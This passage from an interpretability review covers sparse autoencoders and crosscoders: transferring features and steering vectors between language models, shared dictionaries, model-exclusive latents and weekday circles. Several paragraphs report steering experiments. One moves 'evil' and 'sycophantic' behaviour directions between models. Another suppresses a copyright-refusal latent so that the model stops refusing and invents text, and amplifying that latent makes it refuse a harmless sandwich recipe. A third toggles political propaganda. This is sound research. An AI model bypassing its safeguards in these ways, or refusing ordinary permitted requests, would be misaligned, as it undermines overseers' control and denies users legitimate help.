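| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Average of all 20 | 54% | 29% | 32% | 22% |

German and Spanish vectors transferred almost perfectly, while others failed. The larger model's own French result is suspicious, so the transferred vector's higher score may not mean it is better. The larger model's own vectors scored 9% or less for all nine languages from French to Romanian in the alphabetical list. Its French vector worked well in the smaller model, so the direction was probably sound and the problem was something else, perhaps the steering strength. On the other 11 languages, the larger model's own vectors averaged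 54% and the transferred ones 18%. The overall averages of 32% and 22% therefore make transfer into the larger model look better than it was.

Vectors for a language transferred better when that language was common in the web text used to fit the maps. The Greek vector may fail in the larger model because the map was fit on too little Greek, even if both models represent the language in similar ways. Steering for formatting instructions also transferred poorly. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is the markers that separate turns in a chat, which don't occur in ordinary web text.

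### Which features transfer

Chen and colleagues scored individual latents by the attribution correlation between the original in the small model and its transferred version in the large one. Bricken and colleagues used this measure to compare how latents help predict the next token.

To separate features of grammar from features of content, they had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the meaning. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish." They called latents that fired consistently across the versions *structural* and the rest *semantic*. A latent for the last comma in a list would be structural because it would fire on both sentences, while a latent for food would be semantic because it would fire only on the first.

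Between the GPT-2 models, structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic latents tended to transfer either very well or hardly at all. The Pythia and Gemma models showed a somewhat similar pattern. Chen and colleagues suggest that a larger model may use its extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings and represent structure much as a smaller model does.

The way they fitted the maps could produce the same pattern. As they acknowledge, structural latents tend to fire more often, so they contribute more to the squared error, and fitting the map favors preserving them. A latent for geometry might transfer badly because it is rare. The categories are also noisy, since a latent that fires only on the word "But" counts as structural. The semantic latents that failed to transfer came from the smaller model, so they are weak evidence of how the larger model uses its extra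 dimensions.

The researchers also transferred *functional* latents, which affect how the model computes rather than representing a topic or a piece of grammar. Two latents in GPT-2 Small were entropy features, which activate strongly but have directions that barely change any token's score directly. Both kept these properties in GPT-2 Medium. A third latent increases a head's attention to the first token, which effectively switches the head off. In the larger model, the researchers found one head on which it had this effect and another on which it had the opposite effect. These examples are promising, but three latents in one pair of models can't show that functional features generally keep their roles.

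### Could the map create the agreement?

The map between the two Gemma models has more than 8 million adjustable numbers, so a good fit might reflect the map's flexibility more than any similarity between the models. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu demonstrated this problem in image models by successfully stitching in representations from models trained on unrelated tasks and other kinds of data, and even random noise arranged in clusters. If the noise has one cluster for each type of image, a map presumably only has to send each cluster to a place that the rest of the network classifies as that type.

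Chen and colleagues guarded against some of this by evaluating the maps on new passages, so memorisation can't explain the results. They also fitted the maps to the other model's activity rather than its predictions, which makes it harder for a map to succeed by finding any input that happens to produce the right answer. Most latents had much higher attribution correlations after transfer than with a random map, although a few did not transfer or had their effect reversed. Activity mapped from the small model to the large one and back loses almost nothing, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because there are many ways to store a short vector in a longer one and recover it, whether or not the models are similar.

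The steering result is the best evidence against the objection. The German vector was not used to fit the map, but after transfer it changed the second model's behaviour as intended. The map could not have learned this effect from its loss, which measures only how closely it reproduces activity. A useful further control would be to fit a map from a copy of the small model with random weights, then transfer dictionaries and steering vectors through it. Comparing the results would show how much transfer depends on what the small model has learned.

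*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) also moved steering vectors through linear maps. In one example, a vector for dogs from the smaller Gemma model made the larger one write about fleas and obedience training. The paper reports that a linear map fits the decoder directions of the two models' dictionaries better than it fits random matrices. That comparison is less convincing because it pairs latents by number, and the numbering is arbitrary. Any regularity in real dictionaries that random matrices lack, such as a shared average direction, could improve the fit. Shuffling the latents of one dictionary would be a better control.

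### From small models to large ones

Bello and colleagues explain why transfer should work by proposing that models trained on similar data share one universal set of features, which each model projects into its own smaller space. A map from one model to another would first recover the universal representation and then project it into the second model. But projecting into fewer dimensions usually loses information, and no linear map can recover it. Even if the proposal is right, an exact map from a small model to a large one exists only when the small model keeps everything the large one represents. The higher losses that Chen and colleagues measured suggest that the small model doesn't keep everything.

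Moving a dictionary from a small model to a large one therefore tests only whether the large model has the small one's features, and cannot detect features that only the large model has. For the languages that transferred well, findings from the small Gemma model apply to one about four times its size. The weak reconstructions show that a small model's dictionary cannot replace one trained on the large model.

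Mapping a small model's directions into a larger model can also improve descriptions of the small model's latents. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to describe a latent in words, given the latent's direction as input. It uses adapters to map directions from models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters into one with 27 billion. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the resulting descriptions were better than those from a version of the same model trained for the task, but there was no gain for the 4-billion-parameter model. The mapped directions evidently kept enough of their meaning for the large model to describe them, although some of the improvement may come from the large model's greater skill at explaining.

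Chen and colleagues paired only models that belong to the same family and share a tokenizer. *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, a small first project by a newcomer to the field, fitted linear maps among Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models of roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters. The maps worked well within a family, but between families they were too weak to be useful, though better than random guessing. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) instead links models across families by connecting each one to a shared space with a single dictionary.

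## One dictionary trained on several model families

Researchers can train one dictionary on the activity of several models at once, instead of moving a dictionary from one model into another, which can carry over only the latents it already contains. In a jointly trained dictionary, each latent has the same index in every model, so nobody has to match latents or fit a map between activity spaces afterwards. Joint training also avoids the disagreement between separately trained dictionaries, which occurs even on a single model. But it favors latents that serve every model, so it may produce shared latents that a dictionary trained on one model alone would never contain.

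### Crosscoders and relative decoder strength

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder in a note that they describe as preliminary work. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, use a version in which both models contribute equally to every latent. For models A and B, leaving out the offsets, it computes

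$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\big(W_e^A\mathbf{x}^A + W_e^B\mathbf{x}^B\big)\Big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^A = W_d^A\,\mathbf{f}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^B = W_d^B\,\mathbf{f}$$

where σ keeps only the largest activations. The usual sign of sharing is the relative length of latent *i*'s two decoder directions, $\mathbf{d}_i^A$ and $\mathbf{d}_i^B$:

$$R_i^A = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i^A \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i^A \rVert + \lVert \mathbf{d}_i^B \rVert}$$

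A value of 0.5 means the latent contributes equally to both models, and a value near 1 means it contributes almost only to A. Chaudhari and colleagues' rule for counting shared latents corresponds to values between 0.375 and 0.625.

A latent can have a value near 0.5 even when only one model detects the feature. Suppose only A's encoder responds to Arabic script. Since B processes the same text, the latent's activation still predicts part of B's activity, so training will give the latent a long direction in B as well. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that latents exclusive to one model, at the extremes of the scale, are hard to interpret because they tend to fire often and on several unrelated kinds of text.

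Two later designs change how the models share latents. In Universal SAEs, which Thasarathan and colleagues introduced in 2025, the encoder of one randomly chosen model computes the latents for each batch, and each model's decoder reconstructs its own model's activity from them. SPARC, which Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues published in 2026, adds up each latent's activations across all the models and keeps the latents with the largest sums. It also trains each decoder to reconstruct its own model's activity from the other models' latent activations. Before encoding, it scales every activity vector to length one, which discards differences in magnitude between tokens. Both designs come from work on vision and multimodal models, and neither includes a way to add a model without retraining the dictionary.

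### Aligning text across tokenizers

*SharedSAE* extends this approach to four language models from different developers: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The models have different tokenizers, so the researchers first had to decide which activity vectors to compare.

The algorithm extends one that Jiralerspong and Bricken developed for two models. It splits the same text with each tokenizer and finds the shortest stretches that start and end at token boundaries in all of them. Suppose again that two tokenizers split "unbelievable" as un/believable and unbel/iev/able. The algorithm compares "un" with "unbel", which don't match, so it extends the shorter side to "unbelievable". The other side is now shorter, so it adds "iev" and then "able", and the two match. It keeps the activity at the last token of each stretch ("believable" in one model and "able" in the other), because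 by then both models have processed the whole word.

On English web text, 93% of the stretches were a single token in all four models, and the aligned positions made up 91 to 93% of each model's tokens. The algorithm failed to finish only 9 of about 11,500 passages. Seven contained Khmer, Hebrew or Lao script, and two contained 17-digit codes. Different tokenizers are therefore a small obstacle for English. The same alignment can also pair separately trained dictionaries across families.

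### How SharedSAE chooses and trains its latents

Each model has its own encoder and decoder for 32,768 latents. At every aligned position, all four models use the same 128 latents. If $\mathbf{a}_m$ is the list of activations that model *m*'s encoder produces, the method selects

$$I = \mathrm{TopK}_{128}\left(\sum_{m=1}^{4} \frac{\mathbf{a}_m}{\lVert \mathbf{a}_m \rVert}\right)$$

Dividing each model's activations by their Euclidean norm prevents a model with large activations from determining which latents are selected for all the models. For example, suppose two models share three latents and only one may be active. The first model's activations are (3, 4, 0) and the second's are (0, 600, 800). Adding them directly gives (3, 604, 800), so the third latent is selected even though it is inactive in the first model. After division by 5 and 1,000, the sum is (0.6, 1.4, 0.8), and the second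 latent is selected because it is strong in both.

The imbalance in real models is just as large, since typical vector lengths in the four models differ by three orders of magnitude. When the researchers left out the division in an earlier, smaller experiment, Gemma supplied 93% of the total. The division affects only which latents the method selects. The method then uses each model's original activations for those latents, which keeps the information about strength that SPARC discards.

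The training loss has two main parts. Let *E* be the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared length of the vector, and let $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{m \to m'}$ be the reconstruction of model *m′* from the activations of model *m*:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m} E(\mathbf{x}_m, \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m) + \frac{1}{12}\sum_{m \neq m'} E(\mathbf{x}_{m'}, \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{m \to m'})$$

The left-hand sum covers the four ordinary reconstructions, which rebuild each model's activity from its own latents. The right-hand sum, called the cross-reconstruction loss, covers the twelve ways of rebuilding one model's activity from another's latents, after adjusting for the difference in overall scale. A smaller third term revives latents that have stopped firing.

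A dictionary should be usable with only one model running, so half the time during training, one randomly chosen model selects the 128 latents for all four.

The four models share only the numbering of the latents in the dictionary. Latent 8,319, for instance, fires on the word "free" in all four, so a researcher has to label it only once. Each model has its own directions and weights, so the trained system has as many parameters as four separate dictionaries.

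### Reconstruction with one shared dictionary

The researchers trained the system on 3.9 million positions of educational web text, using activity from about 85% of the way through each model. The table shows the share of variance that each method explained on text it had not trained on.

| Method | Qwen3 | Llama-3.2 | OLMo-2 | Gemma-3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dictionaries | 83.8% | 80.7% | 81.2% | 86.8% | 83.1% |
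| *SharedSAE*, one model selecting | 80.4% | 79.4% | 79.5% | 82.1% | 80.3% |
| Universal SAE | 76.0% | 74.3% | 75.0% | 78.7% | 76.0% |
| SPARC, one model selecting | 74.7% | 72.8% | 72.7% | 25.1% | 61.3% |
| Crosscoder | 67.9% | 69.0% | 69.3% | 23.3% | 57.4% |

The loss from sharing one dictionary across models is less than three percentage points on average. The comparison with the older methods is less certain, because the researchers themselves adapted those methods to language models and had to reimplement Universal SAEs from the published description.

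They also replaced each model's activity with its reconstruction and measured the next-token loss. On a scale where 0% is no better than always inserting the average vector and 100% leaves the loss unchanged, separate dictionaries scored 96.3% and the shared one 95.7%. The next-token probabilities changed more than this small gap suggests. For Qwen3, they diverged from the original probabilities by 0.31 with the shared dictionary and 0.19 with its own.

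### Agreement between the models

The next table compares how strongly a latent's activations correlate between models. For separate dictionaries, the comparison pairs each latent with its best match in the other dictionary. "Alone" means latents are selected separately for each model, and "jointly" means they are selected using all four models together.

| Dictionaries | Selection | Median correlation |
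|---|---|---|
| Separate, different models | Alone | 0.43 |
| Separate, two seeds of Qwen3 | Alone | 0.77 |
| *SharedSAE* | Alone | 0.79 |
| *SharedSAE* | Jointly | 0.90 |
| Universal SAE | Alone | 0.00 |
| SPARC | Alone | 0.00 |
| SPARC | Jointly | 0.94 |

The shared latents correlate 1.8 times as strongly as latents matched after training, and slightly more strongly than the best matches between two dictionaries trained on the same model. However, the median correlation in the same-model comparison rises to 0.87 if it includes only pairs in which each latent is the other's best match. That comparison also covers only one model and one pair of seeds.

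The figures for separate dictionaries drop from 0.77 to 0.43 here. Wang and colleagues found only a moderate drop, from 0.81 for two dictionaries of one Pythia model to 0.68 for Pythia and Mamba. The larger drop here is not surprising, because these four models differ in training text and tokenizer as well as architecture, and each latent could match only latents from one layer of the other model.

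Dictionaries trained separately on these four models divide up the models' activity quite differently, yet a single set of latents works almost as well for all four. Both results can hold if the models represent enough of the same information to support one shared division, even though training on each model alone would produce a different one.

### Labels and effects

The practical test of a shared dictionary is whether a label written for one model also fits the same latent in the others. The researchers had a language model describe a sample of 100 latents and scored how clearly each description identified its latent. About 17% of the descriptions were clear in at least one model, meaning they scored at least 0.9, and these averaged 0.85 across all four models. That average includes the models where the descriptions were clear, so the average in the remaining models is somewhat lower.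 Most latents did not get a clear description, but the same was true of the separate dictionaries.

In a stricter test, a labeller wrote four descriptions for each of 90 latents, one from each model's strongest examples, without seeing the others. For 88 latents, all four described the same concept. Fifteen of the 90 represented abstract topics or discourse patterns, so the agreement isn't confined to single words. But the researchers drew most of these latents from a pool selected partly for high correlation across models, so 88 of 90 is not an estimate of the rate of agreement across the whole dictionary.

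Across models, latents are less similar in their effects on output than in when they fire. The researchers added each of 280 latents to each model's activations and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The typical overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched latents. This measure misses some agreement across languages. For example, a latent for geological layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and Chinese words with the same meaning in Qwen3.

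They also steered all four models with 12 latents. Steering at twice each latent's usual strong activation raised the share of outputs containing the intended concept by 30 to 42 percentage points, but made the text less coherent. Random latents at the same strength changed that share by at most 4 points. Latents for topics such as religion and war steered several models, but latents for month names and citation years steered none. Researchers therefore can't infer from a latent's label, even one that is correct in every model, whether the latent will steer any of them.

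### Attaching a new model

After training, the researchers froze the four models' encoders and decoders and attached further models. They trained only the new model's encoder, decoder and offsets, so the existing labels stayed in place. In four tests, they trained the dictionary on three of the original models and then attached the fourth. When the attached model alone selected the latents, it reached about 98% of the explained variance of its own separate dictionary. Its latents correlated with those of the other models as strongly as if it had been included from the start of training, with a median correlation of 0.785.

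The method also worked for models that differed more from the original four. Qwen3.5-2B, in which three of every four blocks use a different form of attention, reached 97%. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct reached 100.6%, and Hunyuan-1.8B, a transformer from another developer, reached 101%. Values above 100% are possible because a separate dictionary is also a trained approximation and may not be the best one.

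The new model must sometimes select the latents during training. When the original models always selected them for Qwen3.5, the dictionary explained 75% of the variance if the original models were used in the selection, but only 35% if Qwen3.5 was used alone.

### Does joint training create the sharing?

SPARC shows that a joint dictionary can appear more shared than it is. Its median correlation is 0.94, the highest of any method, when latents are selected jointly for all the models, but zero when they are selected separately for each model. Part of the high score comes from forcing all the models to use the same latents on the same tokens. With separate selection, about 7,600 latents still match across the models, but the rest show no measurable agreement.

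*SharedSAE* does much better on this test. When each model selects 128 latents separately, an average of 59 appear in all four selections, compared with about 3 by chance. These shared latents explain 72.5% of the variance, nearly as much as the same number of each model's strongest latents (74.6%). The test uses held-out text, and each encoder receives only its own model's activity, so the joint selection cannot produce this agreement at test time.

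The agreement still results partly from training. Half the time, the latents selected by one model had to work for all four, which directly rewards encoders for selecting compatible latents. In the smaller experiment, Gemma alone explained 73% of its variance with this kind of training and 16% without it. *SharedSAE* acknowledges that training optimises two of its three criteria for sharing, the choice of latents and their strength. Training does not directly optimise the third, their meaning.

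Each row of an encoder is also much like a probe. If Gemma's encoder can be trained to fire where Llama's does, then Gemma's activity contains the information needed to do so. But Gemma may not use that information, and a dictionary trained on Gemma alone may not have a latent for it. The experiments include several chance baselines, but no shared dictionary trained on networks with random weights. Such a dictionary might well contain single-word latents too, like the one for "free".

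One ablation strengthens the objection. Without the cross-reconstruction loss, the dictionary reconstructed the models' activations almost as well, reaching 94.3% of the separate dictionaries' explained variance instead of 94.5%. But the median correlation between models fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the number of tokens common to all four models among a latent's 50 strongest fell from 20 to 10. Many dictionaries evidently fit the activations about equally well, and the extra loss favours one with more sharing. Even the lower figures may overstate the sharing that would arise without any constraint to encourage it, because latents were still selected jointly across the models.

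The attached models are better evidence that the latents are not just a compromise among the models used in training. When the researchers left Gemma out of training, it could not influence what the latents represented. Latents selected using the three other models still explained 78.7% of Gemma's variance, about 95% as much as Gemma's own dictionary. In a stricter test, the researchers took both the choice of latents and their strengths from other models and trained only a decoder for Gemma. This still explained about 80% as much variance as Gemma's own dictionary. A large part of Gemma's activity is therefore predictable from how other models respond to the same text, though some of that predictability must come from the words themselves.

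Comparing how the decoder directions are arranged in each model is a check that does not depend on selecting latents. Among latents that all four models use, RSA was 0.31, compared with zero for shuffled pairs. This is higher than the values near 0.2 for published dictionaries of the two Gemma 2 models, even though the four models come from different families. SVCCA was only 0.34, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs. Such a high shuffled score over thousands of latents means that SVCCA kept hundreds of axes, so the 0.34 is not comparable with the 0.70 that Lan and colleagues reported.

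Comparing shared dictionaries trained from different seeds could help show how arbitrary the latents are. The researchers trained three such dictionaries, and their explained variance differed by at most 0.003, but they do not report how many latents the three have in common. The number could be small, as it is for separate dictionaries trained on a single model.

The findings are also limited in scope, because all the training text was English, the models had 1 to 2 billion parameters, and most results come from one depth. The median correlation was 0.72 on Wikipedia articles, which the dictionary was not trained on, so the agreement does not depend on one collection of text. However, the language models may well have been trained on Wikipedia.

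### Reserving latents for one model

*SharedSAE* found very few latents that belong to one model. Of the 1,144 latents that only one model used regularly, it examined the 66 with the weakest evidence of sharing. Of these, 24 responded in just one model, which is 0.07% of the dictionary, and 21 of the 24 belonged to Gemma. The small number may reflect the training method as much as the models. A latent that reduces the error equally in two models lowers the loss twice as much as one that gives the same reduction in only one model, so training favors shared latents.

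Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some of a crosscoder's latents for each model. Their main experiments used a dictionary of 131,072 latents, with 5% reserved for each model and the other 90% shared. A latent reserved for model A has no decoder direction for model B, so it can't help reconstruct B's activations, and training doesn't push it to represent features the two models share.

They first tested the design on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions in 256 dimensions and made 102 of them exclusive to one of two artificial models, 51 to each. They then applied a random linear transformation and an offset to the second model's directions, to imitate the arbitrary axes of real models. They counted a concept as recovered if the cosine similarity between its direction and a latent's was above 0.8.

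Over five seeds, the crosscoder with reserved latents recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder. The advantage was greatest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably the case with real models. All the designs learned shared concepts before exclusive ones, as expected if the loss favours sharing. Better recovery usually came with more false positives, including shared concepts in the reserved latents.

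### Exclusive features in four chat models

Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using 100 million aligned positions from web pages and chats. In a second experiment, they compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

To check that the shared latents correspond across models, they took directions for "evil", "hallucinating" and "sycophantic" behaviour in Llama. For each one, they found the ten shared latents with the most similar directions in Llama and averaged those latents' directions in Qwen, giving more weight to the closer matches. The resulting vectors made Qwen behave in much the same way as Llama. The evidence is a set of example outputs, without a success rate.

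One of the latents reserved for Qwen was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Increasing the latent produced propaganda, and decreasing it produced a more truthful answer. Narrower latents covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great.

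GPT-OSS had one latent that made it identify itself as ChatGPT and another that controlled copyright refusals. Increasing the copyright latent made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter sandwich. Decreasing it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented the requested text. The researchers had not expected this latent, which suggests that the method can reveal differences nobody thought to test for. DeepSeek's model also had a latent for Communist Party alignment, but that model is built on Qwen3-8B, so this is not an independent replication.

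To check exclusivity independently, the researchers fitted a stitching map between the two models and used it to move each latent's direction into the other model. They steered both models with the latent and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so 5 means the effect did not transfer. The political, copyright and identity latents all scored 5. Over 30 prompts, the two main political latents also had strong effects in their own models and almost none in the other.

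A latent with a score of 5 may still represent a feature that both models share. In a random sample of latents with that score, Llama's included ones for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen's included ones for leap years and the Django web framework. Both models surely represent all of these in some way, but a stitching map can fail on rare features. The formula that Jiralerspong and Bricken give also adds the map's offset to every direction, a step that Chen and colleagues avoided. If Jiralerspong and Bricken applied the formula as written, every transferred direction contained a component unrelated to the feature, which could make shared features look exclusive.

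The number of reserved latents is not informative either, because the researchers chose it in advance and training puts most of them to use. More than 5,100 of Qwen's 6,553 reserved latents and more than 4,100 of Llama's were active and interpretable. Claude flagged 251 of Qwen's and 351 of Llama's as worth examining, mostly for general subjects such as violence, hacking and sexual content. Many of these subjects appeared in both models' reserved sets. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the reserved latents do not reflect meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend the method only for finding candidates to test. Like Chaudhari and colleagues, they report no crosscoder trained on two seeds of one model, which would show how many exclusive latents appear when only the seed differs.

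Repeating the Llama and Qwen comparison with different settings and seeds shows which findings are most reliable. The table shows where the main political features appeared.

| Feature | Ordinary crosscoder | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5% reserved, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party alignment (Qwen) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | No | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 |
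| Chinese lending (Qwen) | No | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong (Qwen) | No | No | No | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan (Qwen) | No | No | No | 2 of 3 |

Only the latent for Communist Party alignment appeared in every run, and it ranked 1,898th by relative decoder strength in the ordinary crosscoder. Even for this latent, Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen has a direction with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. Llama may still represent the same political positions through several other latents.

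## Features that recur in dictionaries of large commercial models

Pairing latents, transferring dictionaries between models and training shared dictionaries all require access to both models' activations. For many commercial models only the developer has that access, so everyone else has to compare published descriptions. For example, a reader might notice that two teams each reported a latent for Canada in different models. Such a resemblance is much weaker evidence of a shared feature than a numerical comparison.

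### Resemblances to earlier reports

After matching the latents of their two one-layer transformers, Bricken and colleagues looked for similar features in published work on other models. Their group had earlier found neurons for base64, hexadecimal numbers and text in capitals in one-layer models with a different activation function, and the new dictionaries had latents for all three. The dictionaries also had counterparts to the latents for German and for words in title case that Smith had found in residual stream dictionaries, and to the features for French and for prime factors that Gurnee and others had found.

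The comparison with Goh and others is looser because they studied neurons in models of images and text. Some of those neurons respond to regions of the world. The one-layer transformer has latents for Australia, Canada, Africa and Israel–Palestine. When the grammar calls for a place name, each of these latents raises the scores of names from its region.

Goh and others found neurons for particular people and neurons for emotions. In the one-layer transformer, Bricken and colleagues found only narrow versions of the person neurons, such as a latent that responds to a person's name and predicts the words likely to follow. They found nothing that clearly resembled the emotion neurons.

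### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active at each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Many latents in the larger dictionaries never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

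| Latents | Never fired | Remaining latents | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | About 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | About 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | About 12 million | 11 |

The San Francisco latents are a case of feature splitting. Their number grew roughly in proportion to the number of working latents, so they made up about the same share of each dictionary, although one example can't establish a rule. Other latents in the two larger dictionaries were new, such as a group for earthquakes. The researchers found nothing related to these among the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary. *From Atoms to Trees* (2026) treats splitting as evidence that the model itself organises features in a hierarchy, and builds a dictionary that arranges its latents in trees.

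Latents with similar decoder directions have related meanings. Latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other places in San Francisco, are close to the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. Latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and those for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still. Around a latent for immunology, one cluster concerns weakened immune systems and another vaccines and laboratory techniques, while legal immunity is well apart from both.

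These comparisons all use dictionaries of a single model. A San Francisco latent appears in three dictionaries, which suggests that it doesn't depend on one training run of the autoencoder, but this isn't evidence that another model has it.

### Kinds of feature found in both small and large models

Templeton and colleagues describe Sonnet's latents for simple concepts as similar in some ways to those of the one-layer transformer. The similarity is clearest for countries, since both models have a latent for Canada. Sonnet also has two kinds of latents that Bricken and colleagues had missed. The first kind represents individual people, including Richard Feynman, Margaret Thatcher and Amelia Earhart, and responds to descriptions of the person as well as the name. The second includes a latent for sadness. When the model completed a passage in which John says he wants to be alone, removing that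 latent was one of the two changes that most reduced the score of "sad" relative to "happy".

Model size probably does not fully explain why person and emotion features appear. Lan and colleagues found latents for emotion words even in Pythia-70m. Sonnet also differs from the one-layer transformer in more than size, since its dictionaries are far larger and cover the residual stream instead of the MLP.

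A missing latent is weak evidence that the model lacks the feature. Sonnet can list every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. The model may represent the other boroughs with combinations of latents, just as it could represent New York City by combining a latent for large non-capital cities with one for places in New York State.

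### Feature families

Researchers can also look for recurrence by comparing groups of latents. Ye, O'Neill and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure* that latents form feature families. A family consists of a general parent latent that fires often and several narrower child latents that fire less often, mostly on texts where the parent also fires. A family lies within one dictionary, unlike splitting, which relates dictionaries of different sizes.

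The fuller account is by O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They used a commercial OpenAI model that turns a whole text into one vector, and trained separate dictionaries on the abstracts of 272,000 astronomy papers and 153,000 machine-learning papers. To find families, they first counted how many abstracts activated each pair of latents. If $n_{ij}$ is that count and $f_i$ is the number of abstracts on which latent *i* fires, the strength of the link is

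$$C_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{f_i}$$

Suppose a latent for transformers fires on 200 abstracts and one for image transformers fires on 40, with both firing on 36. The link between them is 36/40, or 0.9, relative to the narrower latent and 36/200, or 0.18, relative to the broader one. The researchers dropped links below 0.1, kept the strongest remaining links that form a tree, and pointed each link from the more frequent latent to the rarer one. Each starting latent and all the latents below it made up a family. The researchers then removed the parents and repeated the procedure to find smaller families.

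Typical families had five to seven members. In astronomy, children fired together with their parent 7 to 12 times as often as with one another, which fits the definition well. In machine learning the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5, so its hierarchy is much less clear. Only 23 to 41% of latents belonged to a family whose description predicted its activity well.

To compare the two subjects, O'Neill and colleagues searched the machine-learning dictionary for the direction most similar to each astronomy latent. Most latents had no close match. The exceptions included some latents in the astronomy dictionary's machine-learning family, and the table shows five of that family's eight members. The last column shows how well a language model predicted which abstracts activate each astronomy latent when given the matching machine-learning latent's label instead of the astronomy latent's own. The score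 is a correlation, so 1 would be perfect.

| Astronomy latent | Best match in machine learning | Cosine similarity | Activation similarity | Change in prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | CNNs and applications | 0.39 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| Transformers | Transformer architectures and applications | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Artificial neural networks | Artificial neural networks | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
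| Regression analysis | Regression techniques and applications | 0.81 | 0.53 | −0.01 |
| Automation and machine learning | Automation in computational processes | 0.90 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the dictionaries share a "semi-universal" set of features where their subjects overlap. The table is better evidence that labels are unreliable. The two latents for neural networks have interchangeable labels but almost unrelated activations, and the most similar pair has the least interchangeable labels. Each prediction test used only six abstracts, so the individual scores are rough.

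They also found ten pairs with cosine similarities above 0.95 and unrelated labels. In one pair, one latent's label was about substructure in dark matter and galaxies, and the other's was about subgraphs. Both latents might represent something more general, such as parts of a larger structure, which the labelling model described in terms of the only subject in its examples. A search by label would have missed all ten pairs. Since one OpenAI model produced all the vectors, even a perfect match would show that a feature recurs across datasets, not across models.

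### Circles of days and months

O'Neill and colleagues checked whether their feature families formed circles or other curved shapes and found none that did. The best-known features that form such shapes are weekdays and months. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found these by searching dictionaries for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped latents with similar decoder directions and reconstructed the model's activity from one group at a time. For the groups that responded to weekdays and months, the reconstructed points lay around a circle in calendar order.

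Engels and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B using questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, not through the dictionary search, although it is often listed with these two models. In those experiments, they moved a model's activity along the circle, and its answer changed as predicted. This is stronger evidence than a matching label because it shows both how the model arranges the days and that a day's position affects the answer.

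Still, a circle may reveal little about the model. Suppose that the similarity between the vectors for two days depends only on how far apart the days are in the week. Let it be 0.5 for neighbours, 0.2 for days two apart and 0.1 for days three apart, with 1 for a day and itself. The two main axes of variation then place day *k* at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

up to a rotation and a change of scale. These seven points form a perfect circle, which accounts for 62% of the variation among the days. Any model that gives neighbouring days more similar vectors than distant ones could therefore produce a circle, and text that uses neighbouring days in similar ways might be enough to cause that. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, cite two recent studies which found that regularities in the data can create such geometry.

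Gupta and colleagues also tested whether points between weekdays on the circle mean anything. They moved the activity in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B steadily around the circle. The model's later activity changed little near each weekday and quickly between weekdays, as if there were seven separate states. Time of day, which might be expected to fill the space between days, shifted the activity by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60° apart. The same sevenfold pattern appeared in Mistral-7B and, less uniformly, in GPT-2 XL. The researchers didn't use dictionaries, but a dictionary with one latent for each day could represent seven separate states well.

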